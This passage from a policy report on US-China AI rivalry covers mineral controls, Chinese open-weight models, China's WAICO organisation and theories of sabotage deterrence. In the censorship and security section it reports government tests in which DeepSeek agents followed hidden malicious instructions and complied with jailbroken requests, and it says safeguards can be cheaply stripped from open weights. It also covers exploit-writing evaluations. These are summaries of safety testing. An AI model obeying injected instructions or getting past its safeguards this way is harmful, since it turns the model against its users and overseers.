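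Japan's case also suggests that reducing dependence on China takes patience, since Japan remained mostly dependent after more than ten years of trying. A group that does not bind its members may find it hard to keep paying higher prices once Chinese supplies resume. Members are also easier targets than the United States. China added 14 EU entities to its export control list in 2026, according to the law firm CMS in *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities*. It also placed 20 Japanese entities, including Subaru, on a watch list.

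Russia could retaliate in a similar way by restricting uranium exports, but with less effect. It supplied about a quarter of the enriched uranium for American reactors in 2023, and restricted those exports in November 2024 after Congress voted to phase them out. American data centres need more electricity, so a shortage of reactor fuel would matter, but reactors refuel only about every 18 months, which gives utilities time to find other suppliers.

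### Deterrence or escalation

The United States and China escalated until late October 2025, each answering the other's restrictions with wider ones. After that, each partly deterred the other. China's controls made Washington suspend a rule it had already issued, which is harder to achieve than discouraging a new one, and American threats helped persuade Beijing to shelve its own. Neither side has since returned to its most damaging measures.

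After the October announcements, Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, wrote that China had "escalation dominance" in rare earths, meaning that it could win at each higher level of the dispute. It added that the United States had real leverage but had been unwilling to use much of it. The truce partly supports this. But Washington had used some of that leverage in May, when it cut off chip-design software, and China gave up its most ambitious controls before they took effect, which it would have had less reason to do if it had been sure of winning a further escalation.

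Both governments have continued to impose smaller restrictions during the truce. In the summer of 2026 American agencies restricted more Chinese equipment and blacklisted 43 Chinese companies over forced labour in Xinjiang. On 5 August Beijing tightened controls on drone-related exports to the United States, sanctioned seven American companies and opened a security investigation into imported printers and copiers, according to *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), a report by CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control centre. Beijing complained that Washington had violated the two leaders' understanding, but it left the rare-earth suspension in place. Washington likewise restricted Chinese companies' use of chips abroad in November, the month it extended the truce.

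Rare earths therefore seem to deter the United States from sudden, sweeping measures, but not from gradually tightening AI controls. They have also given the bloc a purpose its members can agree on. Helberg and his partners signed the Pax Silica declaration six weeks after the truce, and each two-month renewal gives companies in those countries another reason to look for a supplier outside China.

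## Chinese open-weight models as an answer to exclusion

China's mineral controls punish members of the bloc, and its open-weight models also make membership less valuable. Amodei's plan offers countries powerful AI as a reward for joining, which is worth most if they cannot get such AI elsewhere. If a Chinese company publishes a model that is nearly as good, countries can use it without joining the bloc.

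### How published weights weaken the bloc's offer

A company that keeps its weights secret controls who sells its model and can charge far more than the model costs to run. Once a developer publishes the weights, any firm with suitable chips can sell access, and competition pushes the price down towards the running cost. According to the Chinese website Huxiu's digest of *Red Lines*, a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, Chinese open-weight models are priced up to 17 times lower than comparable American models on platforms such as OpenRouter, where developers can use many companies' models.

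The saving per task can be much smaller. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests, but its cost ranged from 53 per cent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent above it.

A country that has downloaded a model also no longer needs its supplier's permission to use it. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Washington later lifted the controls on Fable, but the episode gave even allies a reason to want a model that nobody abroad can switch off.

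Developers who adapt a model tend to stay with it, because they build software around its behavior and would have to retest everything if they switched. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Earlier versions had used American models. Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration the following month.

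These effects change what a third country gains by joining the bloc. It should join only if the AI it can get as a member exceeds the value of what it can get outside by more than it loses by joining, for example in trade with China. Suppose the AI it can get as a member is worth 100 and joining would lose it 30. If the AI it can get outside is worth 40, it gains 60 in AI value, which is more than 30, so it should join. If Chinese open models raise the outside value to 80, it gains only 20 and should stay out. But if it has too few chips to run those models well, the outside value might reach only 55, and it should still join. The bloc's offer therefore depends increasingly on chips, where its lead is larger than in models. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) warns that the American strategy of relying on frontier models could be losing ground to the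 cheaper, open alternative.

### The releases from January 2025 to late 2026

Chinese laboratories first relied on American open models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many of them built on Meta's Llama after the chip controls of October 2022 and the launch of ChatGPT a month later. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, under a licence that permits almost any use. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day as investors questioned whether good AI needed so many chips.

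Other Chinese companies followed with large open models. In *China's AI Policies*, Jernite, Chen and colleagues counted the organisations that since the start of 2025 had published an original model with at least 250 billion parameters on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They found 15 in China, 4 in the United States and 8 elsewhere.

Estimates of how close these models come to the frontier depend on who chooses the tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro, released in April 2026, level with American models about two months old. CAISI included some non-public tests that developers could not have prepared for, and estimated the lag at about eight months. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 had more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

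Moonshot's Kimi K3 made a bigger impression in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena's text leaderboard and cost 40 per cent less. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July. But Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer, and K3 did much worse at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tests of writing exploits (programs that use a software flaw to attack), K3 never took full control of its target, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

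That gap in hacking ability may have closed quickly. In September an American developer reported that the newest open model from Zhipu, also called Z.ai, could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites this finding in a joint report with the House committee on China and notes that Mythos Preview had seemed too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. American developers compete with Zhipu and may gain from alarm about it, but a US government agency also called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet.

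### What the adoption figures measure

Nobody can count all the uses of a model that anyone may copy. Analysts rely on three partial measures.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Downloads** | Each time a person or program fetches the files from a site such as Hugging Face | Whether anyone uses the model, and how many people one copy serves |
| **Derivative models** | Adapted versions that developers publish | Private adaptations inside companies |
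| **OpenRouter usage** | Text that models process through one platform | Chatbot apps, direct contracts with developers, and models on private servers |

Researchers at MIT, Hugging Face and elsewhere found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 per cent of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. Their lead was larger in derivatives. About 63 per cent of new derivative models in September 2025 were built on Chinese models. Downloads of individual Chinese releases vary widely, though. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in late 2025, had a tenth as many downloads after a month as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same stage, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

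Chinese open models grew from about 1 per cent of usage on OpenRouter in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025. By June 2026 GLM-5.2, an earlier Zhipu model, was among the ten most-used of the platform's more than 400 models, according to *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). In November Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet, reported that weekly use of Chinese models was nine times that of foreign ones. This figure probably covers only OpenRouter or a similar platform, whose users shop around for low prices. It is very unlikely to hold worldwide, because most people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini do so through the companies' own apps.

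The figures can also understate Chinese influence. The House committees found that American companies widely use Chinese open models, but that much of this use is hard to track because a developer can adapt a model, rename it and put it inside another product. The evidence shows that China is a major source of models for developers, but not which third countries depend on them.

### State strategy or company choice

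The House committees call open release a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. They point out that the State Council, China's cabinet, has ordered the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who describe combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committees report that state funds and subsidised computing help developers survive heavy losses.

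Di's essay argues for such a strategy more openly. He wants China to deliver a "price revolution" in AI like the one its factories brought to manufactured goods, and says that letting the world "hitch a free ride" on Chinese models thwarts American hopes of a monopoly. But he describes this as the objective effect of what companies are doing and doesn't claim that officials planned it.

Part of Di's plan also conflicts with open weights. He wants foreign users' data and money, but a hospital in Brazil that runs Qwen on its own machines sends Alibaba neither. To get both, Chinese companies would have to sell online services or adapt the models for customers themselves, and many foreign customers choose open weights to avoid sending data to China.

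The companies had their own reasons to publish their models' weights. A developer with too few chips to serve millions of foreign users can let cloud companies abroad run the model on their chips. A developer with few foreign customers also loses little revenue by giving its model away, whereas OpenAI would undercut its main business by doing so. Publishing also brings the developer a reputation, free improvements and a better chance of hiring good researchers.

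DeepSeek's statements fit this account, though they are also good publicity. DeepSeek says it wants to promote "technological inclusivity" through openness. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage in a fast-moving field, and that open source was more a cultural choice than a commercial one. He also said the company's main problem was a shortage of advanced chips, not of money.

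The order of events suggests companies moved first and the government built on their success. Chinese laboratories were publishing models in 2023, two years before the AI Plus programme promoted open source as part of AI policy. The state was already involved, however, having endorsed open-source software in its 2021 Five-Year Plan. Jernite and colleagues argue that Chinese industrial policy now treats open release as infrastructure to organise, in a market with many competing developers. A third country may not care much whether companies or the state drive open release as long as new models keep appearing, but the difference matters if the companies' interests and the state's begin to diverge.

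### Chips and closed models

Free weights are of little use without hardware. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a country would need at least eight of them to hold one copy, and many more to serve a large population. DeepSeek can run some of its models on Huawei's chips, but Huawei cannot yet make enough for China. A third country that uses Chinese models to avoid depending on American ones may therefore still need American chips.

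The strongest publicly available models remain American and closed. A government that mainly wants to translate documents or answer citizens' questions can accept a model some months old, but a government that has to defend its networks against the newest models may not. The Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai also keep some of their models closed while releasing others openly.

### Censorship and security

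In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with leading American ones. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, followed malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading 12 times as often as the American agents did. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many of the false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives that CAISI tested as the American models did.

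Censorship in these models depends on the language used. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Many users in third countries would therefore notice little censorship, and those who retrain a model to remove it may not know which answers to change.

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls, so foreign governments may suspect its motives. But its findings are specific enough to check, since anyone can download the models and repeat the tests. A more basic problem is that safeguards on published weights do not last. The House committees say someone can strip them from Zhipu's newest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also report that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered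 by a DeepSeek model. Governments that China hopes to win over could turn against open release because of such attacks.

### What the bloc's own companies gain

When China publishes an open-weight model for third countries, American companies can use it too. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). According to a news report on Slashdot, the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, and the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase has publicly promoted Chinese models as a way to cut costs. Even the chairmen investigating these companies accept that Chinese models can offer good performance, lower costs and more customisation, in a letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House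 Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

Open release therefore hurts American developers that sell models but helps American businesses that buy them. It also lets American laboratories study Chinese methods. If the aim were only to weaken the United States, this would be an inefficient way to do it. The bloc could respond by publishing better open models, which would benefit third countries but further reduce the value of membership.

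### Beijing's discussions about closing the best models

In the summer of 2026, China's commerce ministry led talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones. Any limits might apply only to future models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Officials were already worried about Mythos, and they discussed making leaks of AI technology a national security offence. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed that developers only register basic open-source tools, but put more advanced ones through security reviews and either withhold the most sensitive models from public release or restrict them to China. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported analysts' warnings that the rules could soon change.

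The draft export controls of October were milder. They exempted published technology and offered near-automatic licences for new open-source releases. But officials can later make those licences harder to get, so the system gives Beijing a way to stop a release if it changes its mind. The draft also includes thresholds that could single out the strongest models, such as more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, more than two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten.

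Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, defended the draft in one of the few direct Chinese replies to Amodei. It called his coalition a small circle of "democratic countries". It also argued that open models undermine the American assumption that AI is safe only in a few hands, because researchers can test a published model for far less than it costs to train one. The point about testing is reasonable, but it doesn't address how anyone would withdraw a published model that failed.

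DeepSeek has begun to address that problem itself. Its policy of 3 December 2026, described in *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), keeps releasing open weights as the default but requires separate approval to do so. DeepSeek will test each model without the filters that protect its online service and rate it on cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation and loss of control.

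| Level in any of the four areas | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| **L1:** weaker than the best open model | Standard safety checks |
| **L2:** at least equal to the best open model, but below the leading closed ones | Extra risk analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| **L3:** at least equal to the leading closed models | The L2 approval, plus evidence of a safe margin below DeepSeek's red lines |

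DeepSeek's policy could keep third countries from getting the models that would end their need for the bloc. But its thresholds depend on what competitors have released. If American companies release stronger closed models, a Chinese model that would have been rated L3 becomes L2 and is easier to publish. DeepSeek also judges its own compliance. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策* (刘, 2026) reports that the ethics committee includes managers and members of the product team as well as safety staff.

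### What a reversal would reveal about motive

If China stopped publishing its best models once they matched American ones, that alone would not show why it had published them before. Companies with better models would have more reason to charge for them. A government that had used free models to win customers would also have a reason to start charging them, and one that had come to see AI as a decisive asset would want to guard it.

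The details would be more informative. If companies closed their models without an order, or used licences to charge large customers, the motive would look commercial. The House committees report that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If Beijing ordered companies to close their models over their objections, that would suggest the state valued control above sales and influence. Limits that covered only models with dangerous hacking or biological capabilities would fit a concern for safety, especially if they applied inside China too. If China withheld weights from most countries but supplied members of WAICO, it would be creating an exclusive group of its own.

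So far, China has published model weights while its models trailed the leading ones, when it gives up less by sharing them. Continued publication would be the best test of its commitment to openness if Chinese models took the lead, because China would then be giving away something others could not get elsewhere. A third country that builds on Chinese weights can keep what it has downloaded, but it cannot yet know whether China would keep publishing if its models led.

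## China's own AI organisation and the contest for members

A third country can download a Chinese model without joining anything, but China also wants members. In July 2026 it founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and within a month American officials had drafted a letter telling partner countries that they could not belong to both sides. Most of the governments concerned would probably prefer not to choose between the two.

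### Balancing and hedging

The political scientist Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states usually balance, or band together against the state that threatens them most, which may not be the strongest one. In his account, a state looks more threatening if it is powerful, close by, well armed for attack and apparently aggressive. A weak state with no useful allies may instead bandwagon, or side with the state it fears.

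Scholars of Southeast Asia later added hedging, in which a state keeps ties with both powers because it cannot tell which will prevail or turn hostile. A state would behave differently in the AI contest depending on which strategy it followed.

| Strategy | What a third country would do |
|---|---|
| **Balance against the United States** | Pool money and technology with China, and accept losing American chips and investment |
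| **Balance against China** | Join Pax Silica and cut its use of Chinese AI |
| **Hedge** | Join both groups if it can, use both sides' technology, and promise little to either |

Walt's theory fits Japan and India well, since both have territorial disputes with China and belong to Pax Silica. It fits Senegal and Brazil less well, because neither power threatens them much and their governments mainly want affordable AI and some say in the rules.

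### From proposal to treaty

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 criticised exclusive groups and called for a larger voice for developing countries. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building, which urged richer countries to help poorer ones acquire skills and infrastructure. The United States supported it, which was easy to do because the resolution did not require any country to spend money.

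A year later, Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in Shanghai and presented a thirteen-point action plan on AI governance (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The Trump administration had published its own AI plan three days earlier, with a programme to export American AI to allies. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said the new body would first draft technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*.

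President Xi Jinping promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025, but no country formally announced that it would join until 29 signed the agreement on 16 July 2026, as Stan (2026) notes in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence helped China present WAICO as an addition to the UN system rather than a rival to it.

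### What the agreement provides

The international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) has gone through the agreement article by article. It confines WAICO to civilian AI and gives it six functions:

- match members that need AI with members that can supply it;
- help members build up their AI skills and capacity;
- align national strategies, rules and technical standards;
- promote joint research and open-source AI;
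- support global governance in line with the UN process; and
- work with other international organisations.

The guidelines that Ma put first now fall under one of six functions. Standards could still matter a great deal commercially, because a country that writes Chinese technical standards into its rules will find Chinese systems easier to buy.

WAICO has two organs, a Council of all members and a Secretariat that carries out its decisions. The Council needs two-thirds of the members present and tries to decide by consensus. If it fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can carry a decision. With the original 29 members, at least 20 would have to attend, and 14 of those 20 votes would be enough. (Magliveras gives 13, which falls just short of two-thirds.)

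China therefore has no veto. If WAICO had 38 members and all of them voted, China would need 12 allies to block a decision. In practice it will have more influence than its vote alone gives it, because it hosts the organisation and has by far the strongest AI industry of any member.

Members will pay annual dues on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which may be adjusted for each country's level of development. WAICO can also earn money from joint projects and accept gifts from companies, individuals and other governments if the Council approves. Chinese AI companies could therefore help fund a body that introduces them to customers.

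The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. Magliveras warns that WAICO could then start work with only three members, two of which would form a quorum, and that its future would be in doubt if few others followed. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, Beijing Daily reported. The foreign ministry said China was the first to do so, which left two more ratifications needed before WAICO could formally exist. The state newspaper Economic Daily praised China for acting in under four months, but the other signatories had the same amount of time and had not yet ratified.

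### Who joined and who stayed out

*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 signatories. Eight of them signed in Beijing two weeks after the ceremony.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Asia** | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
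| **Africa** | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| **Americas** | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| **Europe** | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

In November, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said there were 38 founding members, according to Yicai, but did not name the newest.

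A Chinese government centre estimates that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's land and people. Pax Silica's members have fewer people but far more of the AI supply chain, including the leading chip and memory makers and investment capital from the Gulf states. SESEC notes that most WAICO members have limited technological capabilities. China would therefore supply most of what the organisation has to share.

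No member of the European Union had signed by the end of July, nor had Saudi Arabia, Mexico or Nigeria. Thailand's prime minister attended the Shanghai conference, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing Offers Countries of the Global South an Alternative* (2026), but Thailand did not sign. India's absence matters most because the country has the world's largest population and often speaks for developing countries. Ludovika, a Hungarian university's website, attributes India's absence partly to the membership of Pakistan, which relies heavily on Chinese weapons. India had already joined Pax Silica.

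Some of the signatories fit a pattern of balancing against the United States. Russia, Iran and Cuba are under heavy American sanctions and have good reason to want an alternative to American technology. But Washington would not have let them into its own group, so they gave up nothing by signing.

Vietnam's decision to sign fits hedging better. Vietnam disputes islands in the South China Sea with China, so Walt's theory predicts that it would keep its distance. It signed anyway, but sent only the acting head of its embassy, while Brunei and Togo sent ministers (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). Vietnam may have chosen its signatory for convenience, but its signature is hard to read as a decision to side with China against the United States.

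Some governments on the American side hedge too. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) finds that South Korea, Singapore and India respond to competing AI rules by delaying commitments, aligning with each side selectively and acting as go-betweens. All three belong to Pax Silica, so a government can pick a side on supply chains while keeping its options open on rules.

### The draft letter and Kazakhstan

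*US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (Reuters, 14 August 2026) reported that the State Department was preparing to tell dozens of countries that they would be excluded from the US-led coalition if they also joined China's. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the draft, addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, as warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft also called signing the Pax Silica declaration "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment".

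Many of the 35 had made no such commitment. They had signed only the looser statement, and the draft would have added a condition to it after they had signed.

Only Kazakhstan belonged to both groups. In June it became the first Central Asian member of Pax Silica (The Times of Central Asia, *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO*, 2026). Three weeks later its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev went to Shanghai and praised China's leadership.

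Both decisions make sense for Kazakhstan. Alimzhanov (2026), in *Kazakhstan’s Pax Silica Accession Bodes Well for Foreign Investment*, describes membership as a signal to investors, and Kazakhstan wants Western money for its mines. But it is also landlocked and has long borders with China and Russia, so it must avoid offending either. Successive Kazakh governments have called this approach a "multi-vector" foreign policy.

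The value of hedging depends on how likely Washington is to carry out its threat. Suppose that Pax Silica is worth 50 to a country and WAICO 30, so that belonging to both is worth 80. If Washington enforces its rule, the country leaves WAICO, but the quarrel costs it 20 and it ends up with 30. Let *p* be the probability of enforcement. Belonging to both is then worth:

80(1 − *p*) + 30*p* = 80 − 50*p*

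This beats the 50 from Pax Silica alone as long as *p* is below 0.6. Kazakhstan can reasonably expect *p* to be low, because the Americans want its minerals and would lose them by expelling it. But if WAICO were worth only 5, belonging to both would be worth 55 − 25*p*, and Kazakhstan would do better to stay out of WAICO if *p* were above 0.2. The threat of expulsion is therefore most likely to work on countries that have little that Washington needs and that expect little from WAICO.

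Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian responded on 19 August that China opposed "taking sides and camp-based confrontation" and that countries had the right to choose their own partners (Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026)). China gave up nothing by saying this, because WAICO does not require its members to leave other groups. The draft also gave Beijing a better example of an exclusive bloc than any it had cited since 2023.

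It is unclear whether Washington ever sent the letter. In September RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* still described Kazakhstan as a member of both. Kazakhstan can also back out of WAICO quietly by leaving the agreement unratified rather than renouncing it.

Reuters' report may have deterred other countries from joining. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), which Chatham House published the day before, reports that a Chinese official privately told the institute Beijing planned to expand the membership vastly. WAICO had gained eight members in the two weeks after its launch, but only one more by November. The slowdown is consistent with an effective threat, but also with the willing countries having simply signed at the first opportunity.

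American policy weakened the offer that accompanied the threat. The November 2026 licensing rule for advanced chips covers Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, which are WAICO members, but also Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica. A government that had turned down WAICO to secure American chips could see that membership of Pax Silica had not exempted Singapore from the rule.

### BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation

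China could have worked through two existing groups of friendly or non-aligned states. One was BRICS, whose leaders adopted a statement on AI governance in July 2025, and Magliveras mentions a suggestion that WAICO grew out of it. Leaving aside Saudi Arabia, whose status is unclear, seven of the ten BRICS members had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July 2026, all except India, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt.

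Those absences help explain why China wanted a new body. Two BRICS members, India and the UAE, belong to Pax Silica, and because BRICS decides by consensus, either could block anything aimed at the United States. WAICO can act on a two-thirds vote, and India and the UAE have no vote there.

The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security and economic group that includes China, Russia, Pakistan and most of Central Asia, has a similar problem. Its leaders issued a declaration on deepening AI cooperation, which Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces. The declaration names nine of the SCO's ten member states, but not India. All nine have signed the WAICO agreement.

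BRICS and the SCO remain useful to China for delivering aid. Chatham House reports that China plans about 5,000 training places through cooperation centres with these two groups, as well as with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Thailand belongs to ASEAN and Egypt belongs to the African Union, so both countries could benefit without joining WAICO.

### Whether WAICO is a counter-bloc

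Some Chinese analysts present WAICO as the alternative to an American bloc. A Chinese research institute contrasts an open, multilateral path through WAICO with an American one based on export controls and exclusive groups, according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 also regards WAICO as a parallel institution. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments, he argues that it can matter without replacing existing bodies, because it can train officials and make state control of information seem normal, and its members can then promote China's approach elsewhere.

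In the same collection, Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), sees the organisation mostly as a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries. She expects it to build a group of states that support China's positions at the UN and to open channels for Chinese AI. She also thinks American policy has changed so quickly that China may look like the more predictable partner.

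Blablová's description fits the agreement better. A counter-bloc that balanced in Walt's sense would pool resources against the United States and require its members to make some sacrifices. WAICO excludes military AI and is open to every state, including the United States. It plans no joint frontier model and does not restrict what members sell to Americans. Its members are also too divided to balance together, since they include Russia and Iran as well as Brazil and Kenya, which have close ties with the West.

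WAICO's openness also limits its appeal. Pax Silica reserves some investment opportunities for members, which gives a country a reason to join and something to lose. Countries can get China's main attractions without joining WAICO, because anyone can download its open-weight models and it offers training through other organisations. Only members get a vote in the Council and help finding suppliers, but both are worth little until WAICO starts work.

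An American ultimatum could therefore keep countries out of WAICO without reducing their use of Chinese AI. A government that wanted American chips could decline to join but still send its officials to a Chinese training course and run Qwen on its Nvidia hardware. The United States would find this kind of hedging much harder to forbid than WAICO membership.

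## Espionage, sabotage and threats to data centres

WAICO gives other countries an alternative to the bloc, but it does nothing to slow the bloc's progress. A rival that fears falling behind for good could instead steal the bloc's models or disable the data centres that train them. There is plenty of evidence of copying and intrusion, but no public case of one state sabotaging another's frontier AI project. The debate about sabotage therefore relies on theory, war games and one set of drone strikes in the Persian Gulf.

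### Copying, theft and intrusion

The main American accusation in 2026 concerned distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model large numbers of questions and trains another model on the replies. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller ones that cost less to run. Doing it to a competitor's model usually violates the terms of use, but it doesn't require breaking in, because the weights never leave the competitor's servers.

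In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In April a White House memorandum accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, or training their own models on the outputs, on an industrial scale. Beijing called the accusation groundless. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account records, and the company has an interest in tighter controls. But DeepSeek's own researchers reportedly thought Chinese models could fall further behind if they could not train on American outputs. Their reported view supports the claim that distillation matters, but it is not evidence that any particular company cheated.

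American politicians often group distillation with other kinds of theft. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) describes an April House committee hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". The chairman, John Moolenaar, opened it by calling chip smuggling "a pervasive threat". In January, a San Francisco jury had convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage over documents about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. Smuggled chips and stolen designs help a rival build its own models, but only stolen weights would give it the leader's best model at once. A rival cannot distil a model that a company keeps for internal use.

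Some intrusions look more like preparation for sabotage. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they attribute to the Chinese state, had broken into the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications operators, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. They concluded that the group wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis, since the targets had little value for ordinary spying. China denied involvement, and in October 2025 it accused the US National Security Agency of attacking its national time service. Data centres depend on the same power and water, although the report on Volt Typhoon did not concern AI.

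### How sabotage is supposed to keep the peace

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. It would threaten to disable the rival's project, and the rival could make the same threat. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and think it could deter any state from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence.

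A worried state would first spy on the bloc's AI project, then covertly interfere with its training. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the bloc a chance to back down.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that a bid for monopoly would be hard to protect. Frontier projects need hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take a lot of time and effort, making it harder for the project to stay competitive. A government that expected its project to fail because of these weaknesses would have less reason to start it.

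A state following MAIM would act before the dangerous system existed, rather than threaten to retaliate after an attack, as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore say critics are wrong to ask whether the state could survive a first strike or prove who had sabotaged it. They also hope the threat would lead states to accept inspections, which neither side would otherwise have enough reason to allow.

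The theory depends on four conditions. Rivals must be able to detect a dangerous project early, and they must have some shared idea of what would provoke an attack. The attack must delay the project long enough to matter, and any retaliation must stay limited.

### Whether a rival would see the danger in time

Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research with no human involvement. They think a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, but would take months or years, long enough for a rival to notice and respond.

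In *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, doubts that the line would work. It agrees that states will not ignore such a project, but points out that developers automate their research gradually, so there may be no particular day when they cross the line. A leader could advance in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. A model built to write software would also get better at AI research, even if its developers didn't intend that, and they can improve it further after training. If developers struggle to predict what their own models will be able to do, a foreign intelligence service will find it even harder.

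MIRI also finds the argument circular. Under MAIM, a state would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but it needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Spying could provide the initial evidence, but that evidence would be poor. When Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site from satellite images, the top of its range was about four times the bottom. Such images also cannot show what the chips are computing.

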